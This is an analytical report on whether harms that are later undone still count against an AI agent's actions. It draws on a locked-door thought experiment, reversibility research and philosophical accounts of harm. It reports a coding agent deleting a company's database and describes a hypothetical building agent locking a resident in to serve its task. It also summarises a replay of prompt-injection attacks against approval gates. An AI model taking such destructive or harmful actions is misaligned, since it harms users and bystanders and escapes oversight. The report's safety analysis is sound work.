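# Can harms that are later undone still count against an AI agent's actions?

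## The question and the case used to test it

In AI safety, an action counts as reversible when someone can undo its effects. Companies that deploy AI agents rely heavily on this idea. They let an agent edit a file or reset a password without asking, because mistakes there are easy to fix, but they require a person's approval before it deletes a database. Some researchers also build the idea into training through an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward according to how much it has changed its surroundings. Much of this practice rests on the rarely stated assumption that nobody has grounds for complaint once everything is back where it was.

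That assumption may be false. Some harms, such as pain that has stopped or a fright that has passed, are over and would not show up in an inspection of the world as it is now. The question is whether such harms still count against what the agent did.

In this report, an AI agent is software that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Definitions vary, but this is roughly what they share, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. Such agents are already used in buildings. Russo (2026), in *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo*, reported on one intended to handle all the tasks of property operations, from answering leasing inquiries to assigning and completing work orders.

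Suppose an agent of this sort also controls the door locks. A delivery robot needs a third-floor corridor from 2:00 to 2:40 one afternoon, and the agent's task is to get it through undisturbed. At 2:00 the agent locks the door of one resident's flat, with her inside. At 2:40 the robot has gone and the agent unlocks the door. The building is now exactly as it was at 2:00. (Assume that the lock would have opened at once in a fire, so that the issue is what happened to her and not what might have.) The afternoon can go four ways:

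- (a) She is in pain, and her medicine is down in the lobby where the pharmacy left it. At 2:40 she fetches it, the pain goes, and it leaves no injury.
- (b) She was about to go to the park. She loses 40 minutes that she would have spent there.
- (c) She tries the door, has no idea why it is locked or for how long, and is afraid until it opens.
- (d) She sleeps the whole time and never learns that the door was locked.

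The lock's log is identical in all four cases. They differ only in what happened to the resident between the logged events, and in (d) it is hard to say that anything happened to her.

Version (d) is included because harming someone is different from wronging her. To harm someone is to do something that is bad for her in at least one respect, while to wrong her is to breach what is owed to her. A shopkeeper who wins over a rival's customers harms the rival without wronging him. In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) uses the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's example of an intruder who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves no trace. The intruder wrongs you but apparently does you no harm. Versions (a) to (c) look like harms, though philosophers disagree about what makes something a harm, and therefore about harms that are over. If anything in (d) is objectionable,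 it is probably a wrong.

Locking the resident in is also what AI researchers call a side effect, a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasts a robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, but breaking the eggs is not, because there is no other way to make an omelette. Locking the resident in is like breaking the vase, because the agent could have sent her a message or sent the robot an hour later.

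The same research uses two more terms, state and history. A state describes the world, or the part of it that the agent deals with, at a single moment. In formal models such as the one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the agent repeatedly receives a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. A history is the whole sequence of states from start to finish. In the locked-door case, the last state of the building matches the first, so a rule based only on the last state would give the same result for (a), for (d) and for an afternoon on which the agent left the door alone.

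### What "reversible" leaves open

People who call an action reversible may mean that someone could undo it, that someone will undo it, or that someone already has. An action can be reversible in one of these senses but not another, as an incident from April 2026 shows. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's database in nine seconds (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). The agent used an interface provided by the hosting company, Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab on Railway's behalf, explains that the interface carried out deletions immediately at the time and offered no undo. PocketOS could not recover the data by itself, and its first exchanges with Railway suggested that Railway couldn't either (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Victim of AI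 agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion.

The action looked final to nearly everyone involved, but somebody has undone it. It is more common for an action that could be undone to be left in place. Railway's dashboard, unlike the interface the agent used, already held every such deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could cancel it. A customer who is on a hiking trip for those two days won't cancel the deletion, even though the dashboard allows it.

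Meanwhile PocketOS had been down for more than 30 hours, and rental firms had been without their customer records and bookings. Abdelwahab could truthfully write that the customer was "back up with all their data", but restoring the data did not undo the weekend's disruption.

To say that a harm could be undone, we also need to say who could undo it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent design that saves a snapshot before any destructive step so that everything within the system's own domain can be recovered, but this guarantee doesn't cover an email that has already been sent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set a stricter standard. They call an action exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the prior state, the actor can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The locked door easily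 meets the first two conditions, but I think it meets the third only in version (d), because in the other versions the resident has encountered the lock herself.

Their scheme would probably have stopped the agent anyway, because it requires a person to approve every change to access or to physical things.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay on strategic choices, defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Reversibility is then a matter of degree, so a step that costs a tenth as much to undo as another is ten times as reversible. By this measure, the locking is almost perfectly reversible because one command undoes it. But the definition doesn't count what the resident went through in the 40 minutes before anyone ran that command.

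Whether an action can be undone depends on what has to be restored. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a shallow pool while taking the fastest route through it. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone had carefully balanced the salts in that water for an industrial process, reversing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water was from a dead husband's last bath, the kick can't be reversed. The kick is physically the same in each case. Armstrong concludes that almost all actions are strictly irreversible, and that we call some of them reversible because we can return to a state close enough to the original that we don't care about the difference. Krakovna, replying under the post, suggested that a penalty could give more weight to some parts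 of the state than to others, which still requires some information about what people value.

In the locked-door case, "the state" could mean the state of the building alone or of both the building and the resident. If it means the building alone, the reversal is complete in all four versions. If it includes her body and her memories, (c) looks different, because at 2:41 she remembers being shut in and may not trust the door tomorrow. If it includes every memory and every molecule, no action is ever reversible, and a claim about reversible actions applies to nothing. The charitable reading lies between these extremes and includes people.

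Even that reading misses some harms. In version (a), her body ends up fine. If she also soon forgets the episode, even a complete description of the final state will leave out her 40 minutes of pain. A harm like this, which lasts for a time and leaves nothing behind, is a transient harm. Adding more detail to the final state does not capture transient harms, because they exist only in the history.

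### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected part of the world to the state it was in before the action, or would have been in without it. Compensation gives the affected person something else to make up for a loss that remains. When the agent unlocks the door, it restores the door. If the landlord then reduces the rent of the resident in (b), that is compensation. She may be content with it, but she has still lost her 40 minutes in the park. Waghmare and Sufi put the two in separate classes and point out that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

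The words "was in, or would have been in" cover two different targets. Waghmare and Sufi ran a small experiment on files that shows the difference. An agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the experimenters restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file to its original contents and erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. The experimenters also used a procedure for removing only the agent's edit. It preserved the later work in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not change the file in the other four, where both edits had changed the same line.

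Version (b) has the same structure. At 2:40 the flat is as it was at 2:00, with the resident at home. If the agent had left the door alone, she would have been in the park. Unlocking the door counts as restoration by the first standard but not the second.

### The sufficiency claim

The practice assumes the sufficiency claim, which is that an agent's action does not count against it if someone can put back, or has put back, everything the action changed. Something "counts against" an action if it is a reason against it, even if other reasons outweigh it. If the robot had been carrying a defibrillator, locking the door might have been right, but the resident's pain would still have been a reason not to lock it.

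The claim has a strong form, in which an undone effect counts for nothing, and a weak form, in which it counts, but too little to affect what the agent should do.

A single lost minute in the park refutes the strong form, provided that losing it was at all bad for her and that unlocking the door does not cancel that harm. The weak form is consistent with any number of lost minutes considered one at a time. Refuting it requires an undone effect that is large in itself, such as 40 minutes of severe pain, or a great many small ones that add up. Small effects are more likely to add up this way with software than with a human caretaker. An agent that locked the doors of 10,000 residents for 40 minutes each would take more than 6,600 hours of their time, though it would unlock every door afterwards.

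Hardly anyone defends the strong form explicitly, but it is easier to find in the reasons people give for what they do. IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The stated justification is that all these actions are reversible, so errors can be corrected "without any lasting damage". That may well be true, but it doesn't account for temporary damage. Dayos also requires a request to be low in severity before the agent may handle it alone, and for a botched password reset the weak form seems about right.

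Two related claims are much easier to defend than the sufficiency claim, and it is easy to infer the sufficiency claim from them by mistake. One is that irreversible harm is worse than reversible harm, other things being equal. PocketOS would have been far worse off if the data had stayed lost, and the locked-door case gives no reason to doubt this claim.

The other is that reversibility is a good test among several. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks it as the most important of five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". That still leaves a cost, though, and the severity of the harm is another of the five criteria. The sample instructions in *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also have the agent consider an action's potential impact along with its reversibility. Waghmare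 and Sufi say explicitly that they do not use reversibility to replace severity or authorization. Someone could accept all of this and still think the agent is accountable for something in version (a).

The locked-door case favors the sufficiency claim in nearly every way. The agent undid what it had done to the door without help, on schedule and without burdening anyone else, and nothing in the building is out of place. If an objection remains in any of the four versions, a faulty repair can't be the reason.

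## Why reversibility is used as a test of safety

The best case for the sufficiency claim starts from what designers don't know. Someone who builds an agent cannot foresee everything it might do wrong, so they want a test of safety that works without a list of harms. The argument goes like this:

1. Designers cannot list every harm in advance.
2. If a mistake is reversible, people can notice it and correct it.
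3. Correction restores what matters.
4. Therefore an agent that takes only reversible actions does no harm that matters.

The dispute is about the third premise, called the restoration premise here. The first two are fairly secure, which is a large part of why the conclusion looks so reasonable.

### What supports the argument

Designers don't foresee every harm their systems can cause. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. The problem came to light only after the product reached Asia, where it encountered people lying on the floor. A self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys every traffic rule may still drive through a puddle and soak them. No list of harms written at the design stage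 would have included all of these. The main attraction of testing only whether someone can undo an effect is that it doesn't require such a list.

However, some of the harms in the same survey end almost at once. Cars that swerved left and right to find their lane could panic the driver, and the panic presumably ended soon after the swerving did. The survey treats severity and reversibility as separate properties of a side effect, so an effect can be both severe and reversible. Research has mostly not focused on such effects. Of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare, they class six as suited to irreversible side effects and four as applicable whether or not the effect is reversible, but none is specifically for reversible effects.

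Economists have a well-known argument for keeping mistakes correctable. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop or preserve a natural area when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the area will be worth. Suppose developing it now brings in 5 this decade and 60 in the next, for a total of 65. If preserved, the area will be worth either 100 or nothing in the next decade, with equal odds, for an average of 50. Developing now is therefore better than committing to preservation. But someone who waits can learn what the area is worth before choosing. Half the time they keep something worth 100, and half the time they develop it for 60, for an average of 80. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

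Option value supports the second premise but not the restoration premise. If leaving the area alone made its neighbors lose 20 in the first decade, waiting would be worth only 60 and developing at once would be better, even though the decision to wait would be just as reversible as before. The neighbors' loss still counts in full because option value is only one of the amounts being added together.

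Medicine uses a similar argument. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send current into the brain. Doctors often prefer this to destroying a small piece of brain tissue because they can switch the current off. Jonathan Pugh's *No going back?* (2019) examines what this reversibility amounts to and why it matters, since critics point to signs that some effects may outlast the stimulation. Even if every effect stops with the current, a patient whom the treatment made miserable for a month has still suffered for that month. Switching it off spares her further misery, which is an excellent reason to prefer a treatment that can be switched off, but it doesn't undo what she has already been through.

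*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the setting in AI safety that is closest to this argument. A situation is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, developers can keep collecting data and retraining the system, so that bad behavior changes before anything irreversibly bad happens.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train the system on what it has done. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, relative to an aligned system, within a constant times ρk√T. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1, the total loss may reach 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it may reach 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.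 The average loss shrinks as the system learns, but the total keeps growing.

In the low-stakes setting, corrected mistakes still count toward the total harm, which is only assumed to be bearable. Christiano adds that low stakes do not make a situation safe, since it could still deteriorate through many small steps that nobody understands.

"Correction" also means something different here. Retraining corrects the agent so that it stops locking people in, but it doesn't help the resident who is already locked in. The argument for the sufficiency claim depends on someone correcting the effect of the agent's action, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

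The remaining premise, restoration, is true of many things that agents work on. If an agent renames a file and then changes the name back before anyone looks for it, nothing that anyone cares about is missing. A defender can say the same about people. At 2:41 the resident in version (a) has her medicine, her health and an open door, so she may well lack nothing. But "what matters" can refer to how things stand now or to everything that has happened, and the conclusion needs the second reading, while the premise is much easier to believe on the first.

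### From clean-up rules to learned filters

The first researchers to build restoration into an agent did not think it was enough. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, began with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked how a program could represent harm. They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and gave it two kinds of rule. Write W₀ for the world at the start and Wⱼ for the world after the j-th of n actions. For a condition C, the rules are:

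- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.
- **restore(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb rule therefore applies after every step, while a restore rule applies only after the last. They also differ in rank, since a dont-disturb rule takes priority over the user's orders. Suppose a user orders the agent to free disk space, and a dont-disturb rule protects any file that has no backup on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the planner checks whether it would break the rule. If so, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free the space. If it finds no safe plan, the agent refuses the order.

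Unlike dont-disturb rules, restore rules, such as a rule that the agent must compress again any file it has uncompressed, rank below the agent's orders. The planner first works out how to reach the goal without considering tidiness. It then tries to add clean-up steps and drops any it cannot manage. Weld and Etzioni meant restore rules for tasks like closing drawers and hanging up phones, and they kept dont-disturb for conditions too hazardous for the agent ever to cause. Accepting the sufficiency claim would mean running the agent on restore rules alone.

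In version (c) of the locked-door case, suppose "the resident is not afraid" is true at 2:00, false at 2:10 and true again by the time the agent finishes. A dont-disturb rule for that condition forbids the plan, but a restore rule permits it. Version (a) is harder because "the resident is free of pain" was already false at 2:00, so the agent breaks neither rule by prolonging her pain. A dont-disturb rule about the door would cover all four versions, but only if someone had thought to write it, and by the first premise, designers can't think of everything.

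*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaced the list of conditions with a single requirement, that the agent must be able to return to its home state. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads.) The paper dealt with robots that learn by trying things out. Most exploration algorithms assumed an ergodic environment, in which the agent can reach any state from any other or, informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

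In their definition, an agent starts from a home state s₀ and follows an exploring policy, a rule for choosing actions, until a recall time T. It then switches to a return policy. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

where S_T is the state at recall. The average covers both the states where the agent might be at that moment and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. If δ is 0.9, the helicopter must have a 90% chance of landing safely when its operators call it back.

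The definition is strict because a single return policy has to work for every way the world might be. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that a way back exists but does not know which of two actions leads there, so they count the outward move as unsafe. Knowing that somebody could undo an action somehow would not be enough. The definition is also hard to apply, because deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Their algorithm instead enforces a more demanding condition that it can compute, which rules out some safe exploration.

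The definition depends only on whether the agent ever returns to s₀. It leaves out how long the return takes and what happens on the way, so a return after 40 minutes counts the same as one after 40 years. Neither omission matters much for a helicopter, because one that is back on its pad and undamaged has lost nothing worth mentioning. The restoration premise is therefore close to true in the problem Moldovan and Abbeel were solving, but it becomes doubtful when there is a person in the environment.

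*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to saying outright that reversibility is enough for safety. Its method is based on the intuition that "sequences of actions that are reversible are safe", since the agent can always undo them. The agent learns a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns everything to the start. Before taking action a in state s, it checks Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest case, where the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. If the value is not above a threshold, Q_min, the agent does not take the action and switches to the reset policy immediately.

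In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of "hard" resets, which the agent cannot perform itself, by 78% without increasing the number of steps it needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where the agent pushes a puck, it needed half as many hard resets as an ordinary learner and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as an ordinary learner and ended with a higher reward.

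The purpose was partly to save labor. Outside a simulator, a hard reset means that training stops until someone picks up the robot or puts the puck back. Counting hard resets is a good way to measure that labor, and an action that the robot can undo for itself adds nothing to the count. The count does not measure harm to bystanders, since the experiments had no bystanders.

An agent can also estimate reversibility without learning a way back from each state. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s, within K steps, as

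φ_K(s, a) = sup_π P_π(the agent is in s again within K steps of taking a)

An action's reversibility is the highest chance of returning to the earlier state that any policy π offers. Because this is hard to compute, *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a method that uses the order of events as a stand-in. The method trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the agent's experience came first. A glass on a table always comes before the same glass in pieces on the floor, so the network can order that pair with confidence. A rubber ball falls and bounces back, so "high" comes before "low" only about half the time. If the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, the agent treats the change as irreversible.

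Grinsztajn and colleagues use this estimate in two ways. A penalty reduces the agent's reward for each irreversible change, and a filter rejects any action that looks irreversible and makes the agent choose again. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent that chose actions at random, subject to the filter, kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. In an open field, an agent with the penalty stayed on the path, while an ordinary agent took the shortest route and spoiled the grass.

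Their results also show that an irreversible action can be the right one. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible push. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all the levels, so it must have made such pushes when a level required them, despite the penalty. A strict filter would have blocked those pushes and made the levels that require them impossible to solve.

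*Learning to Undo* (2025) makes two technical criticisms of the method. The network compares only observations that are close together in time, so it can miss a slower return to an earlier state, and the method uses a single threshold for every kind of situation. The paper proposes a replacement that keeps a running estimate of reversibility and adds an explicit step for rolling back mistakes.

A better estimate would not help with transient harms, though. Fear and pain come and go. In a long record of life in the building, a calm resident would come before a frightened one about as often as after. A network trained on that record would therefore class the onset of fear as reversible, for the same reason that it classes the fall of a rubber ball as reversible. Letting the agent observe the residents' feelings would not change this, because the method lets through whatever goes away. (The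 same is not obviously true of relative reachability, a penalty on making states harder to reach, since much there depends on the choice of baseline.)

### What developers do now

For agents that work through software tools, people mostly write down by hand which actions are reversible. The scheme that Waghmare and Sufi published in November 2026 has five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
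|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask every time |
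| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

An action belongs to the class of its most serious effect, and unrecognized tools go into R4. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 went into R4 and only 31 into R1. If these labels are roughly right, an agent that made only exactly restorable changes could use few of the tools that change something.

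Even the count of 31 tools in R1 may be too high. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31, and moved 30 of them from R1 into a more serious class. This is weak evidence about the tools, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. But it suggests that people applying the same definition can disagree widely about what counts as restorable, often because they make different assumptions about who might have seen the change.

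Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, all from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their gate would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their gate would have required approval before all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data.

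The 11 extra catches all came from assuming that an agent that has already read some data could leak it by fetching a web page. If the gate treats fetching a page as ordinary reading, it catches 18, the same as the simpler rule. So the gain came from recognizing that an action that looks harmless could disclose data, which is irreversible. It did not come from interrupting people less, since across 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. We cannot tell from the replay how much harm the gate would have prevented, because nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

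Their experiments on undoing are more relevant to the restoration premise. Restoring a saved file can erase what someone else has written since, as the earlier example of the two writers showed. The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the other writer's row. In another experiment, an agent and then a colleague added versions of code to Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their work. A standard undo command removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place.

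Waghmare and Sufi conclude that "equality with the starting state can coexist with data loss". This counts against the restoration premise even where only files and tables are at stake. A defender could fairly reply that an undo should aim for the state the database would have been in without the agent. That would save the other writer's row, but it improves only the final state. If the agent's table had blocked someone's work for an hour, that person would still have lost the hour. Waghmare and Sufi treat severity as a separate question for reasons like this, and they warn that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

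*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that makes a similar judgment by calculation. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be undone, and at what loss. When an agent proposes an action, the system searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. An exact inverse can score as high as 1. A step that only compensates for the effect scores w(1 − w_loss), where w is that person's confidence in the entry and w_loss is the share lost, for instance to a cancellation fee. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.8, so with full confidence it would allow a loss of 0.1, which scores 0.9, but not a loss of 0.3, which scores 0.7.

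Kang and colleagues tested this on six models in three customer-service settings. It raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings, but it often made stronger models do worse. They point out that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm, and that their score measures recoverability, not overall safety. Locking the door, for example, would score 1 if someone had entered "unlock" as the exact inverse of "lock" with full confidence. It would score the same whether the door was to stay locked for 40 seconds or 40 minutes, because the formula has no term for how long the effect lasts.

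Anthropic's general guidance for its Claude models gives reversibility a smaller role. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list eight factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, and reversibility is part of one of them, severity. The others include how likely the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are and whether the model is the direct cause. The document sets no numerical weights. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its models to apply broad principles rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

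The document is firmer about irreversible harm in two places. It asks Claude not to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even on request. The "or" means that this also covers a severe harm that someone could later reverse. The document also says that humanity need not get everything right as powerful AI arrives, but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". This is the option-value argument on the largest scale, and it is persuasive there because a civilization that can still correct itself has most of its future left. But the mistakes it corrects can still harm the people who live through them.

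By this guidance, the agent in the locked-door case would bear considerable responsibility in version (a). It directly caused the harm, the resident had not consented, and a person in pain is more vulnerable than most. Nobody had told the agent to lock her door, and the document generally sets a higher standard for what a model does on its own initiative. The ease of unlocking the door would count in the agent's favor, but only as part of one of the eight considerations.

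## What the main accounts of harm say about a harm that is over

To hold the agent responsible for the resident's pain in version (a), we have to think that the pain harmed her. Hardly anyone would deny that the pain harms her while it lasts. Whether it still counts as a harm at 2:41, when the pain is gone and the door is open, depends on the definition of harm, and philosophers have several competing ones.

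Rough numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose an ordinary minute is worth +1 to the resident, a minute asleep +1 whether or not the door is locked, a minute idle behind the door 0, a minute of fear −2 and a minute in pain −4. Suppose also that the medicine in (a) works at once, so that without the lock her pain would have ended at 2:00, and that the fear in (c) ends as soon as the door opens. These values are invented, and someone who hates being idle would choose different ones. Most of what follows depends only on whether each value is positive, negative or zero.

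### What would have happened otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms you if and only if you would have been better off without it. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, considers this probably the most widely held definition of harm. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, made the comparison central to his analysis of harming, and Justin Klocksiem, Nathan Hanna and Neil Feit have since defended versions of the account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of the closest possible world in which the event does not occur, meaning the way things would have gone with as little else changed as possible.

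In the locked-door case, let wₜ be the resident's actual welfare in minute t, and let vₜ be what it would have been if the agent had left the door alone. Her loss is the sum of vₜ − wₜ over every minute after the agent acted.

| Version | Per minute without the lock | Per minute with the lock | Loss per minute | Loss over 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pain | +1 | −4 | 5 | 200 |
| (b) Lost time | +1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
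| (c) Fear | +1 | −2 | 3 | 120 |
| (d) Asleep | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlocking the door does not reduce these totals. From 2:41 on, the resident is at +1, as she would have been without the lock, so each later minute adds zero. Unlocking the door does stop the loss from growing, since the loss in (a) would have reached 500 if it had stayed locked until 3:40. But the 200 would shrink only if she were later better off than she would have been without the lock, and restoration aims only to make her as well off as she would have been.

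If this account is right, the restoration premise from the argument for reversibility is false in (a), (b) and (c).

### Harm in one respect and harm on the whole

Someone might reply that the resident could still end up better off. Suppose that in (a) she answers a phone call she would have missed if she weren't stuck at home, and the call leads to something worth 300 to her. The lock has then left her 100 better off. Has the lock harmed her?

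Philosophers answer by separating two kinds of harm. A pro tanto harm is something bad for you in one respect, even if the whole is good for you. An event harms you overall if its bad effects on you outweigh its good ones. In Hanna's example, invasive surgery saves a patient's life. The surgery benefits the patient overall, but its invasiveness is a pro tanto harm, which gives doctors a reason to develop a gentler operation. Similarly, the phone call cancels the overall harm of the lock but not the pro tanto harm, because the resident still spent 40 minutes in pain. An agent that could have arranged the call without the pain should have done so.

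A large enough rent reduction would work like the phone call. Just unlocking the door would not, because it gives her only what she would have had anyway without the agent.

Feinberg resisted this way of talking. He imagined a rescuer who can save a man's life only by breaking the man's arm, and concluded that the rescuer has not harmed him in the full sense, because the benefit outweighs the injury. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), Perry sides with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who holds that the broken arm is a harm and that saving the man's life may justify it. Perry also doubts that harms and benefits can always be offset against each other, because he sees no single interest to which health, dignity, privacy and property all reduce. If he is right, it is a simplification to put pain, boredom and fear on one scale here, and the 200 and the 300 may not be strictly comparable.

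Pro tanto harm matters more for the sufficiency claim, because it is usually a reason against an action even when a larger benefit outweighs it. So even if the resident was no worse off overall, something could still count against the lock.

### If someone else would have locked the door

Suppose the building manager had set a timer that would have locked the same door from 2:00 to 2:40 if the agent had not. The resident would have had the same afternoon without the agent's action, so the counterfactual loss is zero in every version, and the agent appears to have harmed nobody.

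This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces a harm that another cause would otherwise have produced. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) considers such cases fatal to the account. In his example, Jim breaks someone's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The victim has reason to be glad it was Jim, but a broken arm is surely a harm.

Klocksiem and Hanna reply that an event like this is not harmful overall but is still a pro tanto harm. Hanna begins with three ways in which an event can be a pro tanto harm: it is bad for you in itself, it brings about something bad for you in itself, or it prevents something good for you in itself. Pain and fear are bad in themselves, so the lock is still a pro tanto harm in (a) and (c), even with the timer. Version (b) is harder because nothing in it is bad in itself, and the lock prevented nothing good that the timer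 would have allowed. To cover such cases, Hanna suggests adding Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can together harm someone even if none of them makes a difference alone. The lock and the timer together deprived the resident of her 40 minutes in the park.

In another kind of case, the worse alternative is something the same agent would have done. In Hanna's example, a man called Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil. If Knight had not been using techniques he learned in anger management, he would have dismembered Phil instead. On the simple counterfactual account, the choking benefits Phil. By the same reasoning, a building agent that would otherwise have locked the resident in until midnight benefits her by locking her in until 2:40. Hanna instead compares a free act with what would have happened if the person had not freely done anything of that type, and he classifies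 acts by the person's most basic intentions. This gives a sensible answer for Knight, but it's not obvious how to apply it to software, whose freedom and intentions are in dispute.

The opposite complaint is that the account counts too many things as harms. Hanna discusses a case of Ben Bradley's in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. A defender of the building agent could likewise say that it didn't harm the resident in (b), who only missed a pleasant walk.

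Hanna answers that the account does not turn every missing benefit into a harm, because not doing something is usually not an event. He accepts that Batman's change of mind may harm Robin slightly, if Robin would otherwise have received the clubs. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), which takes up both this objection and pre-emption, Klocksiem proposes asking whether it took an intervention to prevent the better outcome. That test separates (b) from a mere failure to benefit, because the resident was on her way out and the agent had to intervene to stop her. If an agent had not told her that the sun was out, she might also have lost 40 minutes in the park, but nobody would have intervened.

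### Before and after

On the temporal comparative account, you suffer harm if you are worse off than you were before, regardless of what might have been. David Velleman defended a version in 2008. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, applies the idea to events, so that an event harms you if it makes you worse off than before. Perry agrees that harm requires some interest to worsen over time, but he doesn't think every such worsening is a harm.

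Whether we find a harm depends on which two moments we compare. In (b), (c) and (d), the resident is at +1 at both 1:59 and 2:41. In (a), she improves from −4 to +1 between those times. Comparing these two moments shows no harm in any version, and this is the comparison that makes the sufficiency claim look plausible.

But it leaves out the 40 minutes in between. The temporal account applies at every moment, so we can ask at 2:10 whether the resident is worse off than she was at 1:59. In (b), she has dropped from +1 to 0, and in (c) from +1 to −2. Adding up the shortfall minute by minute gives losses of 40 and 120, the same totals as under the counterfactual account. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, suggests measuring severity similarly, by multiplying the size of a drop by how long it lasts. If someone's well-being falls from 100 to 50 for ten years, the severity is 500. Unruh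 calls this formula overly simple, but it captures why a temporary loss still counts, though it is less severe than a permanent one of the same size.

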